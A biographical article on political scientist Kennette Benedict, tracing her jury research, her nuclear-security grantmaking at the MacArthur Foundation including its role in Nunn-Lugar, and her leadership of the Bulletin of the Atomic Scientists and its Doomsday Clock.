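# Kennette Benedict's career in nuclear security, from the MacArthur Foundation to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists

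## Political science training and first posts, to 1987

Kennette Benedict is an American political scientist who has worked on nuclear weapons policy since the late 1980s, first as a funder of research and later as a publisher. From 1991 to 2005 she directed international peace and security grants at the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, a large private foundation in Chicago. She then ran the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists until she retired in February 2015. Manhattan Project scientists founded the magazine in Chicago in 1945 to inform the public about nuclear weapons. It sets the Doomsday Clock, which since 1947 has symbolized, in minutes or seconds to midnight, how close humanity is to destroying itself. According to the Bulletin's profile *Kennette Benedict*, she remains a senior adviser to the magazine and lectures at the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public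 Policy.

Benedict's career is of interest mainly because of what she was responsible for at the MacArthur Foundation and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. As Benedict, Platz and Schlater recount in *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking*, MacArthur paid for early work on cooperative security, the idea that rival states become safer by solving shared dangers together than by threatening each other. That work fed into the US programme that helped Russia dismantle nuclear weapons after the Cold War. At the Bulletin she took charge of the widely known Doomsday Clock and redesigned it. She came from outside the field, with degrees in government and political science, and before 1987 she studied how organisations and juries make decisions.

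### Oberlin, Massachusetts and Stanford

Benedict spent her first years in East Harlem, New York, where her parents had founded a ministry for the poor. She told Peter Schwartz, who profiled her for the disarmament foundation Ploughshares Fund, that their work against poverty and racism was "all formative". In a 2019 essay, Benedict called her experience of the women's movement "life altering", because it gave members the confidence to challenge conventional wisdom and demand a say in policy.

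She earned a bachelor's degree in government at Oberlin College in Ohio. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History dates the degree to 1971, while *Speaking Truth to Nuclear Power* (Oberlin Alumni Magazine, 2012) puts her in the class of 1969. Colleges often list alumni under the class they entered with, so both dates may be right. Before her academic career, she worked on law enforcement and criminal justice for a state planning agency in Massachusetts, according to her Women's Media Center biography.

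Benedict earned a doctorate in political science from Stanford University in 1980. Her supervisors, according to Schwartz, were James G. March and Heinz Eulau, two of the better-known behavioural social scientists of their generation.

March studied how organisations actually reach decisions. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, he and Richard Cyert described a company as a coalition of people with different aims, who start looking for a new course when something goes wrong and stop when they find one that is good enough. Economists had usually treated a company as a single decision-maker that surveys the options and picks the most profitable. March later developed the "garbage can" model with Michael Cohen and Johan Olsen. It applies to organisations such as universities, where goals are vague, nobody is sure which methods work and people drift in and out of meetings. Problems, ready-made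 solutions and participants turn up more or less independently, so decisions depend a good deal on which of them happen to be present when a choice comes up. A committee may adopt a solution that one of its members favoured before anyone had noticed a problem, or it may take a decision that leaves the problem unsolved.

Eulau studied politicians with a similar interest in observed behaviour. He belonged to a movement of American political scientists who wanted to measure what people in politics do, whereas older scholars had mostly described constitutions and laws. With John Wahlke and other colleagues, he interviewed state legislators in California, New Jersey, Ohio and Tennessee about how they understood their job. Some saw themselves as trustees, who vote by their own judgement, and others as delegates, who vote as their constituents wish. A third group moved between the two roles depending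 on the issue.

Benedict does not trace her career among foundations, governments and magazine boards to this training in either the profile or the 2019 essay. When she explains to Schwartz what led her to nuclear questions, she talks about her parents and the people she met at MacArthur. In the essay, she mentions studying American politics and democratic theory in graduate school, alongside her first conversations with weapons experts who told her that they could not share what they knew. That experience contributed to her later case against nuclear secrecy.

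### Teaching and research on juries

Benedict taught at Rutgers University in 1980–81 and at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign from 1981 to 1985. These dates come from a biography that was on the Bulletin's website in 2008 and is quoted in SourceWatch's *Kennette M. Benedict*. At Illinois, where Schwartz describes her as a young assistant professor, she taught organisational behaviour and American politics, with particular attention to women and leadership. She reminded Schwartz that she had no background in international relations.

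The Women's Media Center lists organisational decision making, jury decision making, women's leadership and American politics as the subjects of Benedict's research and teaching. Her traceable papers from these years all deal with juries and a practical question about the police.

The exclusionary rule keeps evidence from illegal searches out of American criminal trials. The Supreme Court imposed the rule on state courts in 1961, then narrowed it in the 1970s and 1980s. One possible substitute is to let people sue the police for damages over an illegal search, in the hope that the prospect of paying will deter future ones. In *Cognitions, Attitudes and Decision-Making in Search and Seizure Cases*, Casper, Benedict and Kelly (1988) examined whether such suits could have that effect. Jonathan Casper, the lead author, was a political scientist at Northwestern University, near Chicago.

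Whether a search was legal depends on what the officers knew when they began it, so what they found should not affect a juror's judgment. But people who know how an episode ended tend to think the ending was foreseeable, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. A juror who hears that the police found drugs may therefore decide that they had good reason to search.

Casper, Benedict and Perry (1989), in *Juror Decision Making, Attitudes, and the Hindsight Bias*, tested this with simulated case materials. Their mock jurors were students and adults called for jury service. Hindsight bias and the jurors' own attitudes were both related to the damages they awarded, and the researchers tested a model of how the two affect the award. A Los Angeles Times brief in *The Nation* (1988), which named only Casper, gave figures that very probably come from the same research. Jurors awarded punitive damages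 52% of the time when they learned that the search had uncovered wrongdoing, and more than 65% of the time when it had found nothing or they did not know the result. A judge's order to disregard the outcome did not seem to help.

A gap of at least 13 percentage points is a serious problem for anyone who wants damages suits to replace the exclusionary rule. An officer who searches illegally and guesses right is less likely to be punished than one who guesses wrong, although both broke the same rule. Since officers presumably search where they expect to find something, the deterrent is weakest where they most need it. The evidence comes from mock jurors and invented cases, so the size of the effect in real courtrooms is uncertain.

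An earlier version of this work, *Juror Decisionmaking, Attitudes, and the Hindsight Bias* (Casper, Benedict and Perry, 1987), appeared at about the time she left university teaching for MacArthur. She and Casper also contributed a chapter, *The influence of outcome information and attitudes on juror decision making*, to the book *Inside the Juror*, which came out in 1993, when she had been running the foundation's peace and security programme for about two years.

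### The atomic scientists and their institutions

The people Benedict met at MacArthur belonged to a movement that began at a wartime laboratory in Chicago. She recounted its history in November 2016 in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Kennette Benedict's Interview*. She was speaking from memory, and the museum's editors corrected several of her dates, so some of the finer details may be wrong.

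The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago did much of the early work of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. After the centre of the project shifted to Los Alamos, New Mexico, scientists who had stayed in Chicago began to consider what the bomb would do to a city. In June 1945, a month before the first test explosion, a group of them led by the physicist James Franck set out their views in what became known as the Franck Report. Eugene Rabinowitch, a Russian-born scientist at the laboratory, had a large part in drafting it.

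In Benedict's account, the signatories did not claim the right to make policy, which belonged to politicians. But they knew more than almost anyone about the effects of the bomb, and they believed this gave them a duty, as citizens, to warn others. They proposed that the United States first set off a bomb in front of Japanese officials and other observers, who would then understand what they faced. The government did not take the advice, and in August it dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Benedict believes that the report reached President Truman's desk, though she is unsure how seriously anyone there took it. She regards the report as the start of the citizen-scientist movement in the United States.

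After the war many of the project's scientists returned to the University of Chicago and argued about what they had made. Robert Hutchins, the university's president, gave $1,000 of his own money and $9,000 of the university's for a conference on the consequences of nuclear weapons and to help start a publication. The conference was international mostly in name, but it included economists and sociologists as well as physicists, and social scientists later wrote for the new Bulletin too. Schwartz credits the Bulletin's founding to Rabinowitch, the physicist John Simpson and Hyman Goldsmith. They feared that the government would keep the weapons secret, and they wanted Americans to know what it was doing in their name.

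The founders were interested in more than the bomb. Mecklin (2025), in *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin*, quotes Rabinowitch's remark that they expected the bomb to be "only the first of many dangerous presents from Pandora's box of modern science". Benedict relied on this history decades later, when colleagues objected to her adding climate change to the Clock.

The scientists also disagreed among themselves. Edward Teller, who later became the chief advocate of the hydrogen bomb, at first supported international control of nuclear energy and even a world government. After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, he changed his mind and called for the United States to race ahead. The Bulletin's own people also saw limits to what the public should know. The physicist James Cronin told Benedict that in the early 1970s the board discussed whether to publish the design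 of an atomic bomb and decided against it. Another magazine, *The Progressive*, later went ahead. The founders' case for openness was thus strongest on the effects of the weapons and the policies for using them, and much less settled on how to build them.

By about 1949 or 1950, many of the scientists had found that informing the public was a full-time job and wanted to go back to their laboratories. Other organisations took on parts of the task. The Federation of American Scientists, which local groups of atomic scientists had formed soon after the war, supplied policy analysis to Congress. In 1962 the physicist Leo Szilard set up the Council for a Livable World to help elect senators who would vote for arms treaties. Benedict describes the Bulletin as the one where people published ideas and kept the public informed.

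The Doomsday Clock began as a cover illustration. In 1947 the editors wanted to turn their mimeographed newsletter into a magazine but had almost no money for a designer. Goldsmith asked Martyl Langsdorf, a Chicago painter who went by her first name. Her husband, Alexander, had worked on the bomb and, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette, was one of 70 scientists who protested against its use before Hiroshima. Martyl tried several ideas, including a symbol for uranium, before drawing the last quarter of a clock face to convey what Benedict described to the University of Chicago as "the urgency that all of the scientists felt about controlling this dreadful technology".

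Martyl set the hand at seven minutes to midnight because it looked good there, not because anyone had calculated it. Benedict thinks that at first nobody expected the hand to move. It moved in 1949, after the Soviet test, and again in 1953, to two minutes, after the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested thermonuclear weapons. In 1991, as the Cold War ended, it went back to 17 minutes, outside the quarter of the clock face that Martyl had drawn. The Clock therefore records a judgement rather than a measured probability of catastrophe, and it has as much authority as the people who make that judgement.

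The American and Soviet governments were hardly speaking to each other, so informing Americans could not by itself restrain them. The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, first held in 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, gave scientists from rival countries a place to discuss arms control. Participants speak for themselves, not for their governments, so they can explore proposals that a diplomat could not safely raise. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project, was a central figure. Rabinowitch, who wrote well in both Russian and English, acted as a go-between with Soviet colleagues. Benedict thought another participant, the Harvard chemist Paul Doty, might have won a Nobel Prize had he not devoted himself to talks with the Soviets.

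She also pointed out that the scientists' wives, usually unpaid, did much of the work that kept these organisations going. Ruth Adams, who was married to the anthropologist Robert McCormick Adams, had been Rabinowitch's research assistant while studying for a master's degree at Chicago. She joined the Bulletin's circle in 1945, edited the magazine twice and helped Rotblat and Rabinowitch build up Pugwash. Adams hired Benedict in 1987, while directing the peace and security programme at the MacArthur Foundation.

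## Directing peace and security grants at the MacArthur Foundation, 1987–2005

Ruth Adams had been building MacArthur's peace and security programme for about three years when she hired Benedict. The idea came from Jerome Wiesner, a foundation board member who had advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson on science. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*, he led the creation of the programme in 1984 and began by recruiting Adams to direct it. In the first year, board members, Adams and a panel of advisers debated whether to concentrate on nuclear weapons or also address the underlying causes of war. They kept the programme flexible because they thought people from different disciplines would come up with better ideas.

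The world then had about 70,000 nuclear weapons, nearly all of them American or Soviet, and few newcomers were studying what to do about them. In a published conversation with colleagues, Benedict attributes this shortage to the Vietnam War, which had left many young people too fed up with US policy to go into international security. Government policy centred on nuclear deterrence, preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Wiesner hoped that graduate students and postdoctoral fellows would ask "rude questions" and force established scholars to think about something other than deterrence.

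The foundation therefore paid for fellowships at major universities and, through the Social Science Research Council, for scholars at other institutions. It also gave research and writing grants to individual journalists, activists and independent analysts. The first round of awards came from a $25 million programme. The Harvard Crimson reported in *International Studies Gets Funding Lift* that Harvard received $750,000 over three years, mostly for graduate research and a new society of fellows, and that 24 other American institutions also received money. Adams told the paper that the year's awards doubled the private funds available to universities in the field.

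Benedict worked as a consultant and as deputy director before she took over the programme, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, and she learned the subject largely from Adams. In the early days of the scientists' movement, Adams was usually the only woman in a room full of physicists. Benedict told Mecklin that Adams held the floor by starting a sentence and then lighting her pipe, so that everyone had to wait until she had finished.

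Adams wanted nuclear disarmament, but she was just as interested in the political and social tensions that might lead someone to use the weapons. Benedict agreed, and told Schwartz that she felt "pretty much at home" because Adams talked about cooperation between peoples and righting the wrongs of the arms race. Benedict also worked with Wiesner, the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and John Holdren, and the polio vaccine's inventor, Jonas Salk. She compares her years at the foundation to a long seminar.

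Benedict became director in 1991, after Adams retired, according to both her and the foundation. The museum dates her start to March 1992, and Schwartz also gives 1992. The difference matters because in the last weeks of 1991 Congress passed the law behind the programme's most celebrated success.

### Sums and recipients

The Women's Media Center credits Benedict with recommending more than 1,000 grants worth over $400 million. Schwartz puts her programme's spending at more than $25 million a year, or roughly $350 million over 14 years. An initiative in the former Soviet Union, which he appears to count separately, had more than $50 million to spend. Together, these amounts are consistent with the Center's total. However, the MacArthur Foundation's *2004 Report on Activities* (2004) also gives "more than $400 million" as the foundation's total spending on security over the years, which presumably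 includes grants made under Adams, Benedict's predecessor. The total credited to Benedict may therefore include some of those earlier grants.

Much of the $25 million a year also went to other subjects, since Schwartz lists human rights, population and the environment among those the programme covered. Benedict (2004), writing in the bulletin of the International Network of Engineers and Scientists Against Proliferation, estimated that all foundations together had been giving about $40 million a year to peace and security organisations. The W. Alton Jones Foundation gave $10 million to $12 million of this until it left the field in 2000. If MacArthur's whole $25 million had gone to the same organisations, Carnegie, Ford and the other foundations would have given only about $3 million to $5 million between them.

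The foundation's 2004 report includes a list of representative grants from 2001 to 2004, some of which appear below.

| Recipient | Sum | Years | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard University, Belfer Center | $3.1 million | 8 | Managing the Atom, a project on the security of nuclear material |
| Federation of American Scientists | $2.3 million | 5 | Scientific information on arms control for policymakers and the public |
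| American Association for the Advancement of Science | $2.25 million | 3 | A new centre for science and security policy in Washington |
| University of Maryland | $2.1 million | 5 | Research on methods of cooperative security |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | $1.8 million | 5 | Technical research on international security |
| Stanford University | $1.35 million | 3 | Research and training for scientific advice on security |
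| King's College London | $1.2 million | 3 | A new research and training programme on weapons of mass destruction |
| PIR Center, Moscow | $650,000 | 3 | Training and research on nonproliferation |
| Pugwash | $350,000 | 3 | Arms control work and the recruitment of younger scientists |

The largest sums went to American universities and scientific organisations. MacArthur had given the Belfer Center some of its first money in 1984, and Benedict remembers Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation as "a tiny little program" when the foundation began to support it. She also recommended grants to the Bulletin, which she later ran.

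A typical university grant mostly paid for people. CISAC's *MacArthur Consortium on International Peace and Cooperation* describes a three-year grant that Stanford, Minnesota and Wisconsin shared for a joint programme on international peace and cooperation. A large part of the money went on research assistantships and fellowships for graduate students, and the three universities also held joint seminars and summer institutes. Another scheme sent students from Chicago State University to Minnesota for a six-week course, as part of an effort to attract more women and people from ethnic minorities to the field. Benedict regrets that the scheme involved only two universities.

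Other grants funded specific projects. In 2002 the foundation gave the Monterey Institute of International Studies, in California, $550,000 to employ a scientist in residence and design a way to verify limits on tactical nuclear weapons (MacArthur Foundation, 2002). Earlier treaties had counted missile launchers, so they did not limit tactical weapons, which are not usually attached to launchers.

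The smaller Ploughshares Fund, whose board Benedict later joined, was quicker than MacArthur to back new projects, especially in the confusion after the Cold War. MacArthur often let it take the first risk, then provided more money if a project looked promising. This was sensible because a large foundation takes time to approve a grant and a small one can rarely afford to keep a project going.

By 2004 Benedict was worried about how foundations were affecting the organisations they supported. Donors increasingly wanted measurable results, and they preferred funding projects lasting one to three years to contributing to general running costs. Staff therefore spent more time writing proposals and reports. She thought this could leave an organisation "hollowed out" and less able to raise money later. She thought it also gave small groups a reason to distinguish themselves from their competitors,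 and so to resist merging even when money was short. She still believed that recipients should account for their spending, and suggested that they work out the measures with donors. Her argument drew more on the study of organisations, her subject before 1987, than on anything specific to arms control. It was also a criticism of her own profession, as most of the grants in the table are for named projects.

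### Russia, scientists and Nigerian universities

In 1992 Benedict set up the foundation's initiative in the former Soviet Union, which she directed from offices in Chicago and Moscow. It had more than $50 million to give over ten years to scientists, other intellectuals and their institutions, for work in fields that included human rights, law, the environment, higher education and regional security. She directed it until 2002 according to the Women's Media Center, or until 2001 according to her profile for 100&Change, a later MacArthur competition. The Moscow office stayed open after she stopped directing the initiative, and by April 2005 it had a staff of 11.

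From 2000 to 2005, Benedict directed the science, technology and security initiative, a separate commitment of $50 million. A physicist who spends years on arms control publishes less physics, and a university department has little reason to hire or promote someone for policy work. To address this, MacArthur paid university centres to create tenure-track posts for scientists who wanted to research security policy, and it supported centres in Britain, Russia and China as well as the United States.

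The initiative also tried to get the results to officials. The Jefferson Science Fellows scheme placed five senior scientists in the State Department, and they continued to advise it for five years after returning to their universities. The new centre at the American Association for the Advancement of Science was meant to present technical findings in a form Congress could use. Researchers at the University of Illinois, where Benedict had once taught, studied whether radioactive gases in the atmosphere could reveal secret reprocessing of nuclear fuel. Some of the foundation's security grants in these years went beyond nuclear weapons, to cyberwarfare, drones and the possible misuse of biology.

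In 2000 Benedict also started a programme for higher education in Nigeria. By 2004 it was helping four leading universities rebuild their facilities, teaching and staff, while Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie did similar work in Africa. The programme had no direct connection with weapons, which shows how much latitude her job allowed.

### Cooperative Threat Reduction as a test case

The result MacArthur cites most often is Cooperative Threat Reduction, the US programme that paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union. It is also called Nunn-Lugar, after Senators Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican.

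In Benedict's account, the foundation first paid for research on cooperative security by John Steinbruner, Janne Nolan, Ashton Carter and William Perry. MacArthur and other funders also paid for meetings where members of Congress, who mostly dealt with domestic policy, could discuss international security with experts. At one of these, "around 1992", the experts talked to Nunn and Lugar about cooperative security, and the programme grew out of that conversation.

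Soskis (2013) examined this claim in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, a study of foundations' contributions to the law that draws on histories and participants' recollections. He found good evidence for the first part. MacArthur made seven grants to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, between December 1984 and December 1989. The last was worth $5 million over five years and paid for much of the research in which Steinbruner and his colleagues developed cooperative security. MacArthur and Carnegie also supported week-long seminars for legislators at the Aspen Institute. Nunn was at an Aspen conference in Budapest in August 1991, just after the failed coup against Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev, when another participant invited him to Moscow. He met Gorbachev there and came home convinced that the United States had to help keep the Soviet arsenal under control.

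But her date cannot be right, because the law already existed by 1992. In the autumn of 1991 Nunn and Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, proposed a package of humanitarian aid and help with securing weapons. Many in Congress saw it as foreign aid, the White House gave it little support, and Nunn and Aspin withdrew it in November. On 19 November David Hamburg, the president of the Carnegie Corporation of New York, brought Nunn and Lugar together with Carter, Perry and Steinbruner. Carter presented *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a Harvard study of how control over the weapons could break down if the Soviet Union fell apart. Senate aides stayed afterward to draft a new bill with Carter.

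Two days later Carter repeated his briefing to 16 senators over breakfast. The Senate passed the measure by 86 votes to 8 before the end of the month, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December. The law authorised $400 million from the defence budget, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. Benedict may have been thinking of March 1992, when Nunn, Lugar and several of the experts travelled to Russia and Ukraine to see the problem for themselves, or she may have confused several meetings with one another.

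Carnegie was more directly involved in these events than MacArthur. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012) traces the law to a task force on proliferation that it had funded through Brookings, and Hamburg arranged the decisive meeting. Carnegie also helped pay for the March 1992 trip. An account from the Commonwealth Club, a public affairs forum in California, credits the idea to a Harvard and Stanford team funded mainly by Carnegie. Funders tend to remember their own grants best, but the people in the room also credited Hamburg. MacArthur's strongest claim is to the earlier research at Brookings and to some of the meetings where the senators and the experts got to know each other.

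The bill also had causes that no foundation funded. Nunn was worried about Soviet weapons before he heard Carter's briefing, and his staff and Lugar's were working on a similar plan. In the weeks before the vote, four Soviet visitors, including Viktor Mikhailov, the deputy minister for atomic energy, came to Washington to ask for help. Lugar told the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that a Russian request for money and technicians was "a significant motivation" for the bill, though not the only one. Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed something similar without the foundations, but almost certainly not as fast. The speed mattered because the Soviet Union dissolved before the end of the year.

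Benedict's figures for the programme's achievements are harder to defend. She told her former colleagues that it had deactivated more than 28,000 strategic warheads in Russia and 13,000 in the United States. Lugar's count, which Soskis reproduces, was 7,514 warheads by December 2009, and Benedict had written "over 6,000" in 2004. The programme's count covered the former Soviet Union and never included American warheads. Her larger figures look more like estimates of how far the two countries' arsenals had shrunk since the Cold War.

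Even the smaller number refers to weapons that governments had agreed to give up. Nunn-Lugar helped to deactivate them "under arms control agreements", according to the NTI, a nonproliferation organisation that Nunn co-founded. American money and equipment made it possible to do this safely. The clearest success was outside Russia. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had inherited the world's third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear arsenals, according to the *History of the Nunn-Lugar Program* from Lugar's Senate office, and all three gave them up with the programme's help.

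In her 2004 paper Benedict divided the credit more carefully than in the later interview. She credited the senators with the law, and Perry, who had become secretary of defence, with the negotiations with Russia and its neighbours. She credited privately funded researchers with the original idea and with monitoring the programme afterwards. She called the results "not a bad return for about $2 million in philanthropic investment". That sum is too low to be the full cost, since MacArthur's 1989 grant to Brookings alone was $5 million, although Brookings also spent that grant on other research. The results also depended on the nearly $8 billion that the government had by then put into the programme.

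MacArthur can reasonably claim that when the Soviet Union began to collapse, experts had a worked-out proposal and senators trusted them. Scott Kohler, in a case study that Soskis quotes, thought it would be "a gross oversimplification" to draw a straight line from the grants to the law. Benedict's personal connection to the law is weaker still, because the foundation made the Brookings grants while Adams was director, and the law passed in the year that Benedict succeeded her.

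Her own contribution came mostly afterwards, by sustaining outside scrutiny of the programme for more than a decade. Between 2001 and 2004 MacArthur gave $550,000 to the Russian-American Nuclear Security Advisory Council, which worked to strengthen and expand cooperative threat reduction. Harvard's Managing the Atom project tracked how well Russia and its neighbours were guarding their nuclear material. In 2004 Benedict estimated that the programme had secured only about a fifth of Russia's warheads and material.

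## Running the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2005–2015

Benedict moved to the Bulletin in October 2005, after almost 20 years of making grants at the MacArthur Foundation. She told Mecklin that a grant-maker eventually gets tired of "being everyone's best friend". Victor Rabinowitch, a former MacArthur vice-president and the son of the Bulletin's first editor, sensed that she was ready for something else. He now chaired the Bulletin's board, which had just hired an editor, Mark Strauss, and wanted someone to run the organisation. When Rabinowitch asked Benedict to take the job, she said she did not think it was for her, but he kept asking.

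The Bulletin was short of money and had lost its direction, but Benedict changed her mind about running it because of the Doomsday Clock. MacArthur's communications staff told her how powerful the Clock was, and she had already seen some evidence. In 1998, after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, MacArthur paid for what she describes as the Bulletin's first press conference, and the Clock's new setting was widely reported. By 2005 governments were preoccupied with terrorism, and nuclear weapons were fading from political debate. Benedict also felt that too much of the research she had funded never left the universities. She thought the Clock could help with both problems.

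The Bulletin was already publicizing the Doomsday Clock when Benedict arrived, and she made that effort much bigger. A photograph printed with the Chicago Tribune's January 2026 editorial, *Tick, tick goes the Doomsday Clock*, shows the board's chairman moving the hand back for the press in 1991. A 2002 article reproduced by Notre Dame News mentions "a decade of image overhaul". The University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy understates this earlier publicity when it describes a board that quietly moved the hands every few years to little attention.

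### Paying the bills

Soon after she started, Benedict realised she might not be able to pay the staff the following month. She needed about $30,000, and no grants had arrived yet. A former colleague told her to call ten friends within a week and ask each for $3,000, and he gave the first $3,000 himself. She raised roughly the full amount in that time.

The Bulletin then received larger grants. Before leaving MacArthur, Benedict had told its president, Jonathan Fanton, that the Bulletin would need a lot of money, and he promised to help. MacArthur's list of its grants to the magazine shows $900,000 over three years in 2006 and a total of $1.95 million between 2006 and 2013. The Carnegie Corporation of New York lists another $1.65 million between 2006 and 2014, and the Hewlett Foundation lists $200,000 in October 2006 to develop the website.

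Benedict also obtained money from the Lounsbery Foundation and from NATO. The NATO money came through Thomas Pickering, a board member and former US ambassador to Russia. The University of Chicago gave the magazine free offices at its Harris School. One of Benedict's first hires was Kendal Gladish, who raised money from individuals and wrote promotional material. Benedict estimates that it took two or three years to put the finances in order.

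Her former employer was thus one of her main backers, and she had secured its support before she left. It does not seem to have been unusually generous to her. MacArthur had funded the Bulletin since 1986, the year before she joined the foundation. Its grants from 1993 to 2003, when she ran the peace and security programme, came to about $3.7 million, or around $285,000 a year if spread over the years until she left. The grants made between 2006 and 2013 averaged about $217,000 a year. The earlier money had not made the magazine financially secure either. She struggled to meet the payroll at a time when a three-year MacArthur grant of $750,000, awarded in 2003, had probably not yet run out.

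In 2004 she had complained that foundations preferred funding short projects to covering general running costs, and at the Bulletin she faced this preference herself. MacArthur's 2000 grant had been for general operations, but its last two grants during her tenure paid for a conference on nuclear energy and a computer model of the cost of reprocessing nuclear fuel.

### From print to the web

Benedict thought that the magazine she took over was "all over the map". It ran articles on human rights and regional conflicts, which her programme at MacArthur had also covered. She wanted it to concentrate on science, technology and security, where its authors could draw on expertise that other magazines lacked.

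Cathryn Cranston, a former publisher of the Harvard Business Review who chaired the board for part of this period, pressed Benedict to go further. She argued that the Bulletin should get out of "the manufacturing and shipping business" and look for younger readers online. Benedict agreed, since a website would cost much less than a printed magazine and reach readers abroad at the same time as those in Chicago. Some people warned her that it would not work, and older subscribers said they would stop reading.

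The Bulletin's print edition was evidently in trouble before it ended. The last printed issue was November/December 2008, according to Texas A&M University Libraries. The catalogue numbers it as the fifth of the year, although the magazine normally published six. This fits a complaint in *The Bulletin's Slow Decline* (2008), a reader's blog post, that the January/February issue had not appeared and nobody had announced the gap.

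Benedict lost her editors because of the change, and for about three weeks she had none. Mecklin recalled that the Bulletin had to let people go because of its finances. Benedict recalled that editors devoted to print could not see a future for themselves and left one by one. Both accounts may be true of different people.

Benedict then hired Mindy Kay Bricker, who redesigned the website, found new authors and persuaded her to write a monthly column. At the time of the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, the editorial staff was Bricker and perhaps one or two part-timers. They still produced a special issue, with articles by Benedict, the office coordinator and nearly half the board. Bricker also recruited John Mecklin, who joined in 2011, and Benedict appointed him editor in chief in 2014.

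Two agreements made the magazine easier to find. Through a contact at the Center for Research Libraries, Benedict persuaded Google to digitise the back issues from 1945 on and let anyone read them free. She hoped this would also show libraries and publishers that the Bulletin was worth having. The academic publisher Sage then took on the magazine from September 2010, according to an announcement reproduced by Gazette Nucléaire, a French newsletter. Sage sold it to university libraries around the world, which gave the Bulletin readers in countries such as China, Iran and Russia.

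The arrangement with Sage brought in academic readers but put the magazine behind a paywall. Readers without access to a university library could read everything the Bulletin published during the Cold War for free, but had to pay for much of the new work. The Bulletin still publishes free articles on its website and a bimonthly magazine for subscribers, who were paying $86 a year when the Columbia Journalism Review profiled it in 2020.

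### The new Clock and the new board

Benedict spent much of her first year persuading the board to redesign the Clock, announce its settings more prominently and take climate change into account. Michael Bierut of the design firm Pentagram did the redesign without charge. He kept Martyl Langsdorf's quarter of a clock face and reduced it to two lines, four circles and an arc, all in black. The Bulletin adopted the Clock as its official identity, as Bierut later wrote in Design Observer. Pentagram also redesigned the magazine and made a promotional campaign that placed the Clock over pictures of modern warfare.

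In June 2006, the board began the discussions that led to the Doomsday Clock's new setting. That year it invited outside experts to report on the security of nuclear stockpiles, ageing fail-safe systems, climate change and nanotechnology. Brumfiel (2007) reports in *Doomsday draws two minutes closer* that the board considered several threats, including bioterrorism, before deciding that climate change was nearly as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

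On 17 January 2007 the Bulletin announced the result simultaneously in London and Washington, using a satellite link. Martin Rees, an astronomer whom Benedict knew from MacArthur, was president of the Royal Society and offered its premises in London. The American Association for the Advancement of Science lent its auditorium in Washington. Pam Solo of the Civil Society Institute, an advocacy group, helped pay for the event and provided her public relations firm. Stephen Hawking, one of the Bulletin's sponsors, read a statement.

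CNN broadcast the event live, and it led to more than 1,000 news reports, according to *The Minute Hand That Rocks the World* (Goodman, 2007). Hawking was a large part of the attraction. The timing was also lucky. A few days earlier, the television thriller *24* had shown terrorists setting off a nuclear bomb in the United States, and reporters kept asking about it.

At the time, a single board of directors ran the organisation. It also set the Doomsday Clock, after consulting the Board of Sponsors, a group of eminent scientists that Albert Einstein had helped to found. In 2008 Benedict divided the work between a governing board, which took over finance and communications, and a new Science and Security Board, which advised the editors and set the Clock. The geologist Allison Macfarlane chaired the Science and Security Board until 2012, when she left to head the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

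The reform let Benedict recruit wealthy or commercially experienced people to the governing board without asking them to judge nuclear policy. It also meant that the people responsible for raising money no longer set the Clock, although the Science and Security Board still consulted them. Because the Clock's authority depends on who sets it, this was probably her most important change to how the Bulletin worked.

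The minute hand of the Doomsday Clock moved four times while Benedict ran the Bulletin. The reasons given below come mainly from the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*.

| Date | Minutes to midnight | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | From 7 to 5 | North Korea's nuclear test, fears about Iran, American and Russian weapons ready for launch within minutes, and climate change |
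| January 2010 | From 5 to 6 | US-Russian talks on a successor to the START arms treaty, and pledges at the Copenhagen conference to limit warming to 2°C |
| January 2012 | From 6 to 5 | Little progress on arms reduction or climate change, tension in Asia and the Middle East, and doubts about reactor safety |
| January 2015 | From 5 to 3 | Unchecked climate change, the modernisation of nuclear weapons, the size of the arsenals, and leaders' failure to act |

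The Science and Security Board made the last three of these decisions, and Benedict explained the 2015 one in public. In the Chicago Policy Review's *Tick Tock* (2015), she said that relations between the United States and Russia had been getting worse even before the Ukraine crisis. Each country had about 800 weapons that it could launch within 15 minutes of an order. She also said that the two countries' formal cooperation on threat reduction, which began under Nunn-Lugar, was ending that month.

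### Climate change and the Clock as a measure

Some board members thought adding climate change would dilute the Bulletin's message about nuclear weapons. Benedict recalls that the Chicago Tribune took the same view. The argument was still going on when Mecklin arrived in 2011, though it had begun to die down.

She answered by pointing to the founders' interest in other technologies, and the back issues support her point. The Bulletin published an article on deliberately changing the climate in 1961. In a 1978 cover story, the meteorologist William Kellogg asked whether mankind was warming the Earth and answered with an "unqualified 'yes'".

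The founders' wide interests show that climate change belonged in the magazine, but they do not settle whether it should have affected the Clock's setting. The 1980 setting, which Benedict does not mention, is a better precedent. The Bulletin justified moving the hand that year partly by citing "crises of resources" and weak international institutions, as well as stalled arms talks. The Clock was therefore not a purely nuclear measure even before 2007, although nearly everyone may have thought of it as one.

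Many people still treat the Clock as a warning about nuclear weapons. The Tribune's January 2026 editorial used it to call for new arms control efforts and did not mention climate change. This suggests that adding climate change to the Clock did not dilute the nuclear message as badly as opponents had feared.

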